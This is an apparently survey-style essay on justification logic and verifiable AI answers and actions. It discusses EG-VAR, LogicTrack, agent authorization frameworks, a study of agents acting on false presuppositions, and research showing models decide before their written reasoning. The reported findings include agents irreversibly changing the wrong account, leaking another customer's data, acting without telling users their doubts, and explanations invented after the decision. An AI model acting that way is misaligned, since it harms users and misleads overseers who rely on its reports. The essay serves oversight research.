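The crater proof is easy to write in Artemov's notation. Let M be "row r has the largest diameter", N be "the name in row r is Cleopatra" and C be "Cleopatra is the largest crater". Let m and n be the two tool results, and let l be the lift.

1. l:(M→(N→C)) (lift)
2. m:M (tool result)
3. n:N (tool result)
4. [l·m]:(N→C) (application, from 1 and 2)
5. [(l·m)·n]:C (application, from 3 and 4)

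The term has the same form as the engineer's evidence when her release rule required both passing tests and a review. The other parts of the two systems match less well:

| Justification logic | Closest part of EG-VAR |
|---|---|
| Basic evidence | Tool results |
| Constants | Lean's standard axioms, EG-VAR's fixed library, and the lifts |
| Application | Applying a function in Lean |
| Sum | None |
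| Proof checker (!) | The Lean kernel, but outside the language |
| Factivity | None |

The lifts are constants only in a broad sense, like the protocol rules that Studer put into the constant specification, because they are not laws of logic. They also work slightly differently from line 1 above, because a lift in Lean is a function that takes evidence for M and evidence for N and returns evidence for C.

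EG-VAR has evidence only for statements about the world, and "there is verified evidence for C" is not one of them. Its record therefore cannot contain a certificate like !t, as a record in LP can. No axiom in Ren's listing leads from verified evidence for C to C. This absence of factivity seems right for tables, which may contain mistakes.

Ren cites Artemov in a passage on uncertainty that describes graded evidence as "operationally close to a justification term", and lists him in an appendix among the paper's theoretical influences. Ren does not claim to use justification logic, and no rule or theorem in the paper depends on Artemov's axioms. Lean's kernel implements type theory, where checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type, as in the Curry-Howard correspondence. The closest counterpart of a justification term is thus the Lean term the model's proof produces, and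 the graded evidence is its type.

### What 120 out of 120 measures

Ren's main test used 120 questions from TableBench, a collection of questions about tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone and 113 with tools. It answered 114 correctly when Ren limited it to the operations approved for each table, and all 120 with EG-VAR.

In this test, EG-VAR also received a formal goal for each question, written in advance by the same pipeline of models. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of checking proofs, and Ren acknowledges that proof checking alone did not close the gap. One of the six questions that accounted for the difference was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The model with tools gave a time of day, 08:36, but the reference answer was a date, 27 November 1954. EG-VAR could not make this mistake because its goal already specified the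 date column.

Another of the six asks for the total population of the regions where the Manchu share is above a threshold. The reference answer, which EG-VAR matched, is 3,123,625,869. That is more than twice the population of China, where nearly all Manchu live. The sum probably counts people more than once, perhaps because the table has rows for totals as well as for single regions. Lean accepted the sum because the numbers in the selected rows do add up to it.

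Most of the proofs are short, and a single piece of evidence was enough for 88% of the questions. One of the longer examples is the question of how many more executions a table of Inquisition tribunals lists for Córdoba than for Valencia. Its proof needs four tool results, and Lean checks that (17+19)−(2+0) is 34. The kernel would reject the proof if a figure were missing or the subtraction were wrong, so here it does more than pass on a tool's result.

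An appendix also describes a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained because the table had no suitable lift, while the model with tools happened to answer correctly. This is hard to reconcile with a score of 120 out of 120, and Ren does not explain it.

### Tables with false entries

The question about Egypt and Yemen comes from a set of tests on altered tables. Ren made two panels of 20 questions that each compare two things, such as the populations of two countries. One panel has large changes, such as an Italian GDP of $50, and the other has small ones, such as a height of 4,500 metres for Mont Blanc, which puts it just below Monte Rosa. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the altered table.

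| Panel | Model | Table only | With tools | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large changes | Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Large changes | Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Small changes | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Small changes | Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

EG-VAR followed the table every time, but so did Haiku, the weaker model, once it had tools. Sonnet with tools made errors only on country populations in the first panel, and only on Egypt and Yemen and on the GDPs of Madrid and Berlin in the second. Before the first panel, Ren set the criterion that such errors should appear in at least three of the five subject areas. Ren reports that they appeared in only one, and the second panel was a response to this.

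These tests also show that a "verified" claim can be false. The table EG-VAR consulted supported the false claim that Yemen has more people than Egypt, so EG-VAR verified it. Ren's formal language is supposed to describe the world and not just the table, but the threat model excludes corrupted data that gets past the runtime's checks.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A user would normally ask a question in English, without a formal goal. Ren therefore repeated the main test with Sonnet writing the goals. The system gave 101 correct answers out of 120, and abstained or gave up on 8 questions. Ren attributes 2 further disagreements to faults in the benchmark and 5 to ambiguous questions where the model had recorded its choice of reading. The last 4, or 3.3%, were errors in translating the question, and Lean accepted a proof in each case:

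| Question | What the formal goal got wrong | Verified answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many hurricanes occurred in September? | It required the exact entry "September", but the column has entries like "September 1979" | 9 | 19 |
| What is the average market value of the top 5 oil and gas companies? | It left out "top 5" | 241.6 | 276.06 |
| What is the difference in total goals between the top forward and the top midfielder? | It used league goals | 6 | 7 |
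| What is the average prominence of peaks of at least 3,000 metres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo? | It left out the country | 2,345.8 | 2,606.25 |

A companion paper, *EG-VAR*, describes such answers as "formally checked against the wrong empirical claim". They pass because Lean receives only a formal goal F′ and a proof, and checks that the proof establishes F′. If the question asks about F, getting from t:F′ to evidence for F requires evidence that F′ implies F. This cannot be a step in the proof, because F exists only as an English sentence. Lean doesn't catch a faulty lift either, because it accepts the lift as an axiom.

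The football question shows this. Sonnet also answered 6 when it had tools but no Lean, probably because of the same misreading. EG-VAR answered 7 in the main test, where it received the correct goal, and 6 when Sonnet wrote the goal, so the difference came from the goal rather than the proof. EG-VAR's wrong answer carried the label "verified".

Ren reports a lower error rate, 1.7%, for the stronger model Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus attempted only the nine questions on which Sonnet had mistranslated, aborted or run out of attempts. Two translation errors remained, and the 1.7% rate is correct only if Opus would have made none on the other 111 questions.

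Some errors would be easy to catch. In the question about mountains, the model's note described a filter by country that its formal goal didn't contain, and a program could compare the two. Ren has also built a version in which three models translate the question independently, but has not evaluated it. Agreement among the three would be weaker evidence if they tend to misread questions in the same way, much as two speed estimates from one radar signal don't count as two sources.

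*From Prompts to Proof Obligations*, another companion paper, proposes attaching to a written answer a "formal sidecar" that specifies the exact proposition, the source it relies on and when the system must abstain. A reader could then notice that "top 5" is missing from the formal goal, but only if they understand the formal version and compare it with the question.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

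EG-VAR translates a question once, whereas *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's reasoning step by step while the model is writing it. Each step has to list its premises, any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into a formal language, and the solver Z3 then tests whether the premises and the assumption could be true while the conclusion is false. If this is impossible, the step is valid. The car's program traced its conclusions in the same way.

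A second check tests whether the premises come from the problem, whether the background assumption is acceptable, and whether everything is consistent, since contradictory premises imply any conclusion. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the assumptions conflict with the problem, with instructions to be lenient and report only direct conflicts.

LogicTrack combines the two checks into a score for each step. If the score is too low, the model receives the reason the step failed and rewrites it. After two failed attempts, the program keeps the highest-scoring version, so a finished argument can still contain steps that failed.

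Hu and colleagues tested seven mostly small models on eight sets of reasoning problems. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of problems with a correct answer and no failed step rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, still less than half. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on tax law problems, the share of steps that failed the check rose from 55% to 68%.

Hu and colleagues also trained models on the corrected arguments to notice their own mistakes without a solver. The trained version of Llama 3.1 got 68.1% of the answers right, compared with 56.8% for the original model with the solver. But it scored lower (39.2% against 47.2%) on a measure that weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that passed, because that share was smaller on average.

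LogicTrack has more opportunities for translation errors than EG-VAR because every step needs a translation. Hu and colleagues do not measure how often GPT-4o-mini translates a step correctly. They also use the same kind of check to guide the model and to measure its improvement, so part of the gain may come from wording that is easier for GPT-4o-mini to translate. LogicTrack doesn't use justification logic. Its log records each step's premises, conclusion and solver result, but not a term that shows how the premises combine. It takes the problem's premises as given, whereas EG-VAR gets its facts from tools.

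### Separating discovery from justification

Both systems let a model find an answer by any means and rely on something other than the model to check it. Bowers and Ludäscher propose this as a general principle in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. They borrow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how people discover a result and how they justify it. In their view, an AI system should deliver each answer with evidence that others can check without trusting the system, and the kind of evidence should suit the subject. They have not yet implemented the full framework, but they illustrate it with conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

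In one conversation, the user asks whether N = 474,397,531 is prime and keeps demanding better evidence. The model eventually produces a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N−1 = 2·3·5·251³ and a suitable number a. To check the certificate, one confirms that a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and that a^((N−1)/p) does not for any of the four primes p. If both hold, the powers of a give N−1 different remainders that share no factor with N, which is possible only if N is prime. Checking the factors takes little work, even if they are hard to find. The model also wrote the argument as a Lean project, and Lean accepted it.

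Law has no equivalent of Lean. In the other conversation, the model reads the briefs in a US Supreme Court case and maps 40 arguments and the attacks and supports between them. When the user asks for a way to verify the map, the model writes a short Python program. The program tests whether every attack and support connects two arguments on the map, but it also prints "Temporal consistency verified" without testing anything about time. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to judge whether the program can be trusted. The justification is not independent of the discovery when the same model writes both the answer and the checker.

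Their paper also contains, apparently by accident, an example of a valid proof attached to the wrong claim. A table summarizing the two conversations gives the first question as "Is 74,397,531 prime?", without the initial 4. The Lean proof is correct, but it is about 474,397,531, and the number in the table is divisible by 3.

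## Authorizing an agent's action

Unlike a wrong answer, a wrong action can do harm before anyone reads the agent's output, for example by deleting a folder or cancelling a stranger's flight. The record of an action therefore has to support both the statement that the agent may take the action and the facts behind this permission. In the release example, the team's rule r supported the permission and the test log x supported the facts. That example treated "the team may release this version" as an ordinary sentence R, but deontic logic, the study of obligation and permission, has its own notation for such sentences.

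### Duties with reasons

In standard deontic logic, OA means "A is obligatory". The logic adds an axiom to the modal logic K to keep duties consistent. Two common forms of the axiom are ¬O⊥, which means that nothing impossible is obligatory, and ¬(OA∧O¬A), which means that no two duties conflict. They seem to make different claims, but each implies the other in this system. In Sartre's dilemma, someone has promised Jones to meet him now and has promised Smith not to meet Jones now. People do make such conflicting promises, but the resulting duties are a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

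Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency and permission in deontic justification logic*, compare versions of these principles that mention reasons. Their shorter paper, *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023), reads t:A as "A is obligatory because of reason t" and studies two axioms:

- jd: ¬(t:⊥), so no reason makes a contradiction obligatory.
- noc: ¬(t:A∧t:¬A), so no single reason makes both A and its opposite obligatory.

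If s is the promise to Jones and t the promise to Smith, then s:A and t:¬A seem compatible with noc because the reasons are different. But the sum s+t supports whatever either promise supports, so it is a reason for both A and ¬A, which noc forbids. Faroldi and colleagues therefore drop the sum operation from the version of the logic meant to tolerate conflicting duties. The operation works for pooling two volumes of an encyclopedia, but no single promise was made both to meet Jones and not to meet Jones.

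Dropping the sum is not quite enough. The formula ¬A is short for A→⊥, so applying t, the reason for ¬A, to s, the reason for A, gives [t·s]:⊥. Two ordinary promises then combine into one reason for something impossible. The axiom jd would make this a contradiction, so it excludes conflicting promises even without the sum. The axiom noc permits t·s only with a suitable constant specification. If one constant c justifies every formula of the form ⊥→F, then c·(t·s) is a reason for both A and ¬A, which violates noc again. Giving each axiom its own constant avoids this.

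Limiting the constants also helps with Ross's paradox, in which a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Deriving a reason for A∨B from t:A requires a constant for A→A∨B, so the derivation fails if the specification omits that constant. However, some theorems then no longer have terms.

An agent's record also has to separate reasons for duties from evidence for facts. *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) has separate terms for each and applies them to the Protagoras paradox. Protagoras teaches Euathlus law, and Euathlus agrees to pay after winning his first case. Euathlus takes no cases, so Protagoras sues him for the fee. If Euathlus wins, the contract obliges him to pay but the verdict does not, and if he loses, it is the other way round. Naming the contract and the verdict as separate reasons removes the formal contradiction, although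 a judge would still have to decide which reason prevails.

Standard deontic logic defines "A is permitted" as ¬O¬A, meaning that there is no duty not to do A. This definition is a poor basis for authorizing an agent because an auditor cannot inspect the absence of a duty. The engineer's form, [r·x]:R, works better because it requires a positive reason for the permission.

### Approval before credentials

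Companies usually authorize a program by giving it credentials that cover everything it might need to do. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, argue that this is unsafe for AI agents, which can issue valid commands at the wrong time or against the wrong target. In their system, an agent has no standing permission to make high-stakes changes. It proposes a change, and a program called the Justification Engine writes a "Justification Proof" with five fields:

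| Field | Example: shutting down a server |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Terminate this particular server |
| State snapshot | Its traffic, owner and protection tags, the services that depend on it, and any current incidents |
| Policy basis | The rules for destructive actions, with their version |
| Risk assessment | Critical if other services depend on the server |
| Execution limit | This action on this server, within five minutes, if it has no active traffic |

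Seven evaluators then examine the same document. They include a simulator, a link to a human reviewer, and programs that check policy, dependencies and risk. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes. Some evaluators can veto changes to protected resources. If the change passes, a broker issues a temporary credential that covers nothing beyond the execution limit. The system stores the proposal, the evaluators' votes, the credential and the outcome in one record.

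He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. They compared it with standing credentials and with a simple policy check followed by execution under standing credentials:

| Result | Justification Proof | Policy check | Standing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Average resources open to change per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
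| Decisions an auditor could reconstruct | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

The new steps took 58 milliseconds on average. He and Yu also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With a single evaluator in place of the vote, 61 of 200 malformed evaluations would have led to approval. Without the temporary credentials, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approved action would have succeeded.

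These figures show that the prototype enforces its own rules against failures its designers chose. The count of 336 unsafe requests that the policy check let through is also hard to interpret. He and Yu attribute these to outdated or missing information, but they also report that the check stopped none of the 300 attempts to exceed an approval, which they count among the unsafe requests. If both figures are right, outdated or missing information explains at most 36 of the 336.

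The system doesn't use Artemov's logic. A Justification Proof records the premises and a verdict but no term showing how the verdict follows from the premises under the policy. It is therefore not a proof in the logician's sense, and each evaluator has to work out the derivation again. According to He and Yu, evaluators that share a data source offer less protection than their number suggests. If each evaluator returned a term for its conclusion, a program could detect the shared source, as with the two speed estimates from one radar signal.

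### Policies that travel with the action

He and Yu's evaluators all belong to one system and see the same policies, but organizations that exchange data may be unable to share their policies with each other. If a hospital must show that a patient consented to the processing of a cancer file, that duty alone reveals something about the patient, so the hospital cannot simply publish all its rules.

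Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, let agents write fragments of policy and send them only to those who need them. An action then goes through three stages:

1. The agents settle on an agreement, a small set of rules that they keep synchronized.
2. The agent that wants to act combines the agreement with fragments it has received from others. This combination is its justification.
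3. Any observer can evaluate the combined policy and check that it contains no error and permits the action.

An earlier version of the paper, *JustAct+* (2025), shows how the language can stop one agent from speaking for another. In its example, only Bob may state the rule under which he deletes a certain data set. If Amy states it, her fragment produces an error, and any justification that includes the fragment is invalid.

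The main guarantee is that nobody can later refute a correct decision that an action was permitted, whatever policies other agents add. The rules may contain "unless", so a new fact can remove a conclusion, but the decision still holds because observers evaluate only the fragments in the justification, which stay the same.

But the acting agent chooses those fragments. If the agreement permits access to Pam's file unless she objects, Bob can leave her objection out of his justification. An agreement that requires Pam's consent is safer, because Bob cannot write her consent himself.

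Esterhuyse and colleagues formalized the framework in the proof assistant Rocq, implemented it in the programming language Rust, and reproduced the usage scenarios of Brane, an existing system for processing medical data. They fixed the agents' behaviour in advance, so the case study does not show how well a language model would assemble a justification. The framework leaves open whether a system should prevent forbidden actions or punish them afterwards.

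### A record for every lasting change

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for the reasoning behind an agent's commitments. A TRACE record contains the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, and the "warrant", the often unstated premise that connects the evidence to the claim. It also includes the tests the claim faced, what failed, what is missing, and a verdict. The system may not save a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation without such a record.

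In their example, an agent plans a flood rescue. A model of the area predicts with high confidence that a route will work, but its own scores show that the situation is unlike the data behind the prediction. The agent therefore records the decision as postponed and requests a drone observation. It adds the result to the record as a revision, keeping the earlier entry, and changes only the part of the plan that depended on the prediction.

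Evidence and warrant correspond closely to x and r in the engineer's term r·x, and the partial revision resembles withdrawing evidence in Renne's logic. Unlike justification terms, TRACE also classifies each claim by type, such as an observed association, a prediction about an intervention, or a recommendation, and each type has its own standard of evidence. Justification logic can treat these claims as different formulas, but its axioms set no standard of evidence for any of them.

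The rescue is a illustrative example rather than an experiment. Chang and Chang specify a benchmark that measures compliance with TRACE's own policy, but they report no results from it. They claim that TRACE will explain decisions better, but not that it will improve the decisions themselves.

### When an instruction licenses an act

All three systems check an action against a policy. An instruction can also rest on unstated assumptions, which linguists call presuppositions. For example, a user who asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes there is exactly one such reservation. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when a presupposition is false.

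They call an action licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions:

- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true. A search that lists every match, for example, returns one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent raised the question with the user, who then decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorized the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

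In the main experiment, 36 earlier models each received 16 kinds of instruction, five times per condition. Each model could search for records, open them, and take one irreversible action. Zhao and colleagues varied what the search returned, and ran three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) on selected conditions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted:

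| Matching records | What the search returns | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80 | 96–100 |
| Two | The first record only | 79 | 93–100 |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| Two | The first, with this limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38–81 |
| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Two | Both records | 20 | 0 |

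An agent here is never authorized to act when there are two matches and it has not asked the user a question. When the search included the second record only in its count, 23 of the 36 earlier models acted in more than half of their runs, compared with 6 when it listed both records. Most could report the count correctly if asked. Models rarely acted when they opened the second record, but they acted in about three quarters of the runs where they did not. The newer models always opened it.

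The second row tests the tool more than the agent. If every permitted lookup returns the same results whether one record exists or two, an agent can't tell the two cases apart, so before asking a question it will act equally often in both. Zhao and colleagues prove this, and also that an added check, such as a line in the prompt, must reduce action by the same amount in both cases. Such a line cut action under the count from 54% to 9%, but it also made agents more reluctant to act when there was only one record.

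A second experiment added a claim by the user. In one set of tasks the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says that it is empty, when it may contain one file. In the other, the user says that only one record matches. This table covers the earlier models that acted in at least 80% of runs when nothing was wrong, 18 for the matching tasks and 27 for the folder tasks:

| Task | Nothing wrong | Problem counted | Problem listed |
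|---|---|---|---|
| Matching record, no claim | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| Matching record, "there is only one" | 98% | 78% | 33% |
| Empty folder, no claim | 83% | 67% | 69% |
| Empty folder, "it is empty" | 95% | 28% | 29% |

The claim made agents more careful about the folder and less careful about the reservation. One explanation is that these models check a claim about the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about other records unless they can see those records. Zhao and colleagues say only that this explanation fits the results, because the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject.

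To test disclosure, they made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier models. Twelve of these acted when the search counted a second match, and 11 of the 12 told the user about that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Being able to undo the action made agents more willing to act but no more likely to tell the user about the second match.

The last experiment added a second customer, with the same name and zip code, to 87 tasks from a retail benchmark. Another language model played the real customer, who knew their own street address. Thirteen earlier models had these results:

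| What the account search does | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the only customer with that name | – | – | 66.0% |
| Returns only the first match, the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with streets partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

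Even two of the newer models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations when the search returned only the wrong customer. With masking, agents often disclosed the other customer's street name when asking which address was right. The zeros in the last row follow from the design, provided the user is truthful. Someone else who knew the street could still get into the account, so a real shop would also need to verify identity.

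### The reservation in justification notation

Zhao and colleagues call a claim "settled" when it is true in every state compatible with what the agent has observed, which is close to the box of epistemic logic. They don't use justification terms, but writing the example with them shows which observation is missing.

Let F be "reservation FR-5113 is in Sophia Silva's name", E be "exactly one reservation is in her name", T be "two reservations are in her name", and C be "the agent may cancel FR-5113". The evidence consists of the instruction (u), the record in view (x), the count (n), and a reason (k) that two is not one.

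1. u:(F→(E→C)) (instruction)
2. x:F (record)
3. n:T (count)
4. k:(T→¬E) (arithmetic)
5. [u·x]:(E→C) (application, from 1 and 2)
6. [k·n]:¬E (application, from 4 and 3)

Line 5 is an incomplete permission because it still needs evidence for E. No term for C follows from these lines. If one did, erasing the terms from its derivation would leave an ordinary derivation of C from F, T, T→¬E and F→(E→C). But C doesn't follow from these four statements, since they are all true when F and T are true and E and C are false.

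The agent can complete the permission by asking the user. If the user chooses FR-5113, the answer is direct evidence for C, and the agent no longer needs E. If a complete search had found only one reservation, its result l would have been evidence for E, and [(u·x)·l]:C would have followed. Disclosure is harder to record because the agent may tell the user only after acting. A checker that approves actions in advance could at most attach a duty to tell the user to its approval, perhaps among the obligations in He and Yu's execution limit.

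Suppose the user adds "there is only one". The agent can use this claim as evidence y for E and get [(u·x)·y]:C, a complete term for the cancellation, even though k·n is evidence against E. Artemov's logic keeps the evidence on both sides, as it did with the radar and the lidar. The action fails the licensing standard because the user made the claim before the agent raised the problem. A checker using justification terms would therefore also have to look for evidence against each premise, as Pandžić's default reasons allow.

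### What a rule engine already gives

A company could authorize agents with an ordinary rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from stored facts and rules. In Datalog, the simple rule language behind JustAct's policies, every conclusion comes with a tree showing the rules and facts that produced it. For the engineer's decision, the tree would have the release rule at the top and the test result below it, the same information as r·x. Evaluation is automatic, and two engines with the same rules and facts reach the same answer. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, also lets a solver analyse policies, and its developers used Lean to prove properties of the engine.

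For a single decision under fixed rules, justification terms add little. Justification logic and Datalog differ more in how they treat missing information. Datalog counts a fact as false if no rule derives it, and an extended version lets rules depend on a fact's absence. A programmer might write "the agent may cancel a matching reservation if there is no other match". If the search returns only the first record, the engine finds no other match, approves the cancellation, and produces a tree explaining why. In justification logic, the lack of evidence for a second reservation is not evidence for E, so the justification for the permission remains incomplete.

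The programmer can get the same protection by requiring a positive fact, such as "this search lists every match". This fact would need a reliable source, as EG-VAR's tool results do, because an agent could otherwise supply a guess. Justification logic makes the requirement harder to forget, but someone still has to notice that the instruction depends on E.

Terms also let us state rules about evidence. For example, the rule "The agent may cancel if a second program has verified that l shows only one match" refers to l:E, which LP treats as a formula. A rule engine can imitate this by naming each piece of evidence and storing facts about it, which may be simpler for one or two such rules. But if several organizations check each other's evidence, the programmer would have to write rules for application and verification, which justification logic already includes as axioms.

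Both kinds of record show that a permission follows from certain premises, but neither has to contain the agent's motive. He and Yu deliberately exclude the agent's reasoning from a Justification Proof, so a flawless proof could accompany a shutdown that the agent proposed for a different reason.

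## Whether the recorded evidence is why the system acted

Suppose the engineer releases version 7 because a customer is waiting, and checks the test log only afterwards. The log shows that the tests passed, so she can write [r·x]:R, and every line of the derivation is correct. The term records a good reason for the release, but she didn't act for that reason. Philosophers call the missing connection the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a reason and a belief held for that reason.

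Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors at a murder trial. Both paid attention and have the same strong evidence that the defendant is guilty. The first believes he is guilty because of this evidence, and the second because he looks suspicious. The belief is justifiable for both jurors, but only the first juror's belief is justified. If each wrote down the evidence from the trial, their records would be identical.

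### What t:F leaves open

In the barn example, t:F could mean "the driver believes F for reason t", but Fitting models do not require t to be the reason the driver believes F. Let G be "the defendant is guilty" and t the evidence from the trial. Both jurors believe G, and t is admissible evidence for it. These models require nothing more, so t:G is true for both jurors.

Egré and colleagues come closer, because their logic has separate formulas for "r supports F", "the agent accepts r" and "the agent believes F". It can describe a juror who believes G without accepting any reason for it. But suppose a juror accepts both the trial evidence and the defendant's looks as reasons for G. Her belief follows from either one, and no formula expresses which she relied on.

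One could add a formula for "the agent did A because of t", with its own term as evidence. That evidence would have to come from outside the logic, as a sensor reading does, rather than from the derivation of [r·x]:R, because the claim is about how a particular agent works.

### How to look for the real reason

On most accounts, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a related account, in which a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or abandon it after losing the reason. This is easier to test, since one could remove an agent's test log and see whether it still goes ahead with the release. Other philosophers think it is enough for the person to consider the reason a good one. But asking a language model why it acted only produces more text, which may be another explanation made up afterwards.

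Philosophers disagree about whether evidence must cause a belief for that belief to count as knowledge. In an example by Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes, because of a tarot reading, that his client did not commit the last of eight murders. He then finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The argument alone could not convince him, because he badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught. Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge, and Alvin Goldman disagrees. Someone deciding whether to hire this lawyer again has reason to side with Goldman, since the lawyer would have rejected the same argument if the tarot reading had indicated guilt.

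Testing an agent by taking evidence away can also give the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from Alvin Plantinga in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops a cup of tea and scalds his leg. If he had not seen Sylvia, he would not believe that his leg hurts, but seeing her is not his evidence that it does. Similarly, an agent might stop because a gap in its input disrupts its processing, not because it has lost its evidence.

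The opposite error arises when the engineer has two sufficient reasons, such as passing tests and a manager's waiver. She may rely on both and still release when one disappears. Kevin McCain's definition of basing sets such redundant causes aside. It also requires that the reasons be enough to sustain the belief without any other direct cause. For the release, this suggests a second experiment that keeps the rule and the log but removes the waiver, the waiting customer and anything else that might have prompted the decision.

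Even then, the agent might use the right evidence in the wrong way. Turri describes a man called Lacy, who knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He concludes that the Spurs will win, but he uses a rule that lets him infer anything from any two statements. The term s·t fits his premises and conclusion exactly, yet he could have drawn the same conclusion from two facts about the weather. To detect this, one has to change the evidence, not just remove it. An agent that releases whenever it finds a file called "test log" would stop if the file were missing, but would still release if the log showed a failure.

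### Answers that come before the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent could build its record from this text. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured when the answer settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added the marker that normally ends it, and made the model answer at once. This gave them a series of answers for each question, beginning with the model's answer before any reasoning. They tested five open models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the range across these six settings:

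| Task | Answer never changed | Answer never changed, ignoring brief changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 59–73% |
| Problems with a numeric answer | 8–31% | 13–38% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 63–100% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 96–100% |

For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions overall. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words). That average seems to exclude questions on which the answer never changed, where all the reasoning came after the answer. On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change.

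Choosing a tool is the task closest to an agent's action, and the first answer almost never changed in that task. This casts doubt on any record that presents the written reasoning as the cause of the choice. The reasoning mattered much more for numeric problems, where the answer usually changed at least once.

However, an early answer does not show that the model ignored the evidence. Datta and colleagues removed only the model's own reasoning and left the rest of the prompt in view. A model with the test log in its prompt might choose to release because of the log before writing any reasoning, and then correctly cite the log as its reason.

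Reasoning that comes after a decision can still be part of why a model keeps that decision, if the model would have changed its answer on finding a mistake. This seems uncommon in these tasks, since Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question by stopping Qwen3-4B's reasoning early, and its accuracy fell by less than 2%. Their models are small by current standards, and they note that larger ones may behave differently.

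### Removing the cited passages

A model can also have the right information and fail to use it, like the second juror. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that assigned one word to a first key and another word to a second key, with filler text in between, and then asked for the first word. In one setting, when Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a simple classifier could still identify the right one from the model's internal state 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

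Karim and colleagues also propose a check for written reasoning. The model lists its claims, the passages that support each claim, and its confidence o. A separate verifier model then estimates the probability that the claim follows from the text, once with the whole text (p₁) and once with the cited passages blanked out (p₀). The check compares two amounts of information, in bits:

- Required information: D(o, p₀)
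- Observed information: D(p₁, p₀)

Here D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1−a) log₂((1−a)/(1−b)), which measures the information needed to move a probability from b to a. If the observed information is less than the required information, the cited passages do not justify the model's confidence.

Suppose an agent claims with 90% confidence that the tests passed, and cites the log. The verifier gives this claim a probability of 70% with the log and 5% without it:

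- Required: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.95) ≈ 3.43 bits
- Observed: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.95) ≈ 2.17 bits

The claim fails, because the log supports it but not strongly enough for 90% confidence. With a probability of 95% from the verifier, the observed information would be 3.82 bits and the claim would pass. (Karim and colleagues give about 3.2 bits for the move from 5% to 90%, but their formula gives 3.43.)

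The comparison can fail in two ways. If the verifier assigns the claim a 90% probability even without the cited passages, the required information is zero, so the claim passes with any citation, including an irrelevant one. The formula also doesn't account for whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability. If the log lowers it from 50% to 1%, the observed information is 0.92 bits, which exceeds the 0.53 bits required for 90% confidence. The verifier labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither, which should catch the second problem.

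In a test with long artificial prompts, Mistral-7B's answers were right 99.5% of the time when its reasoning passed the check and 63.7% of the time when it failed. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 81–83% of the cases that passed the check and 60–62% of those that failed. But only 21–25% of these cases passed, so many correct answers failed it.

Passing the verifier's check therefore predicts a correct answer, but it gives little evidence that the model based its answer on the reasons it cited, because the probabilities come from the verifier, not the model. If an agent consults tea leaves and then cites the log, the verifier's probabilities will still show that the claim depends on the log. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass with reasons it made up afterwards.

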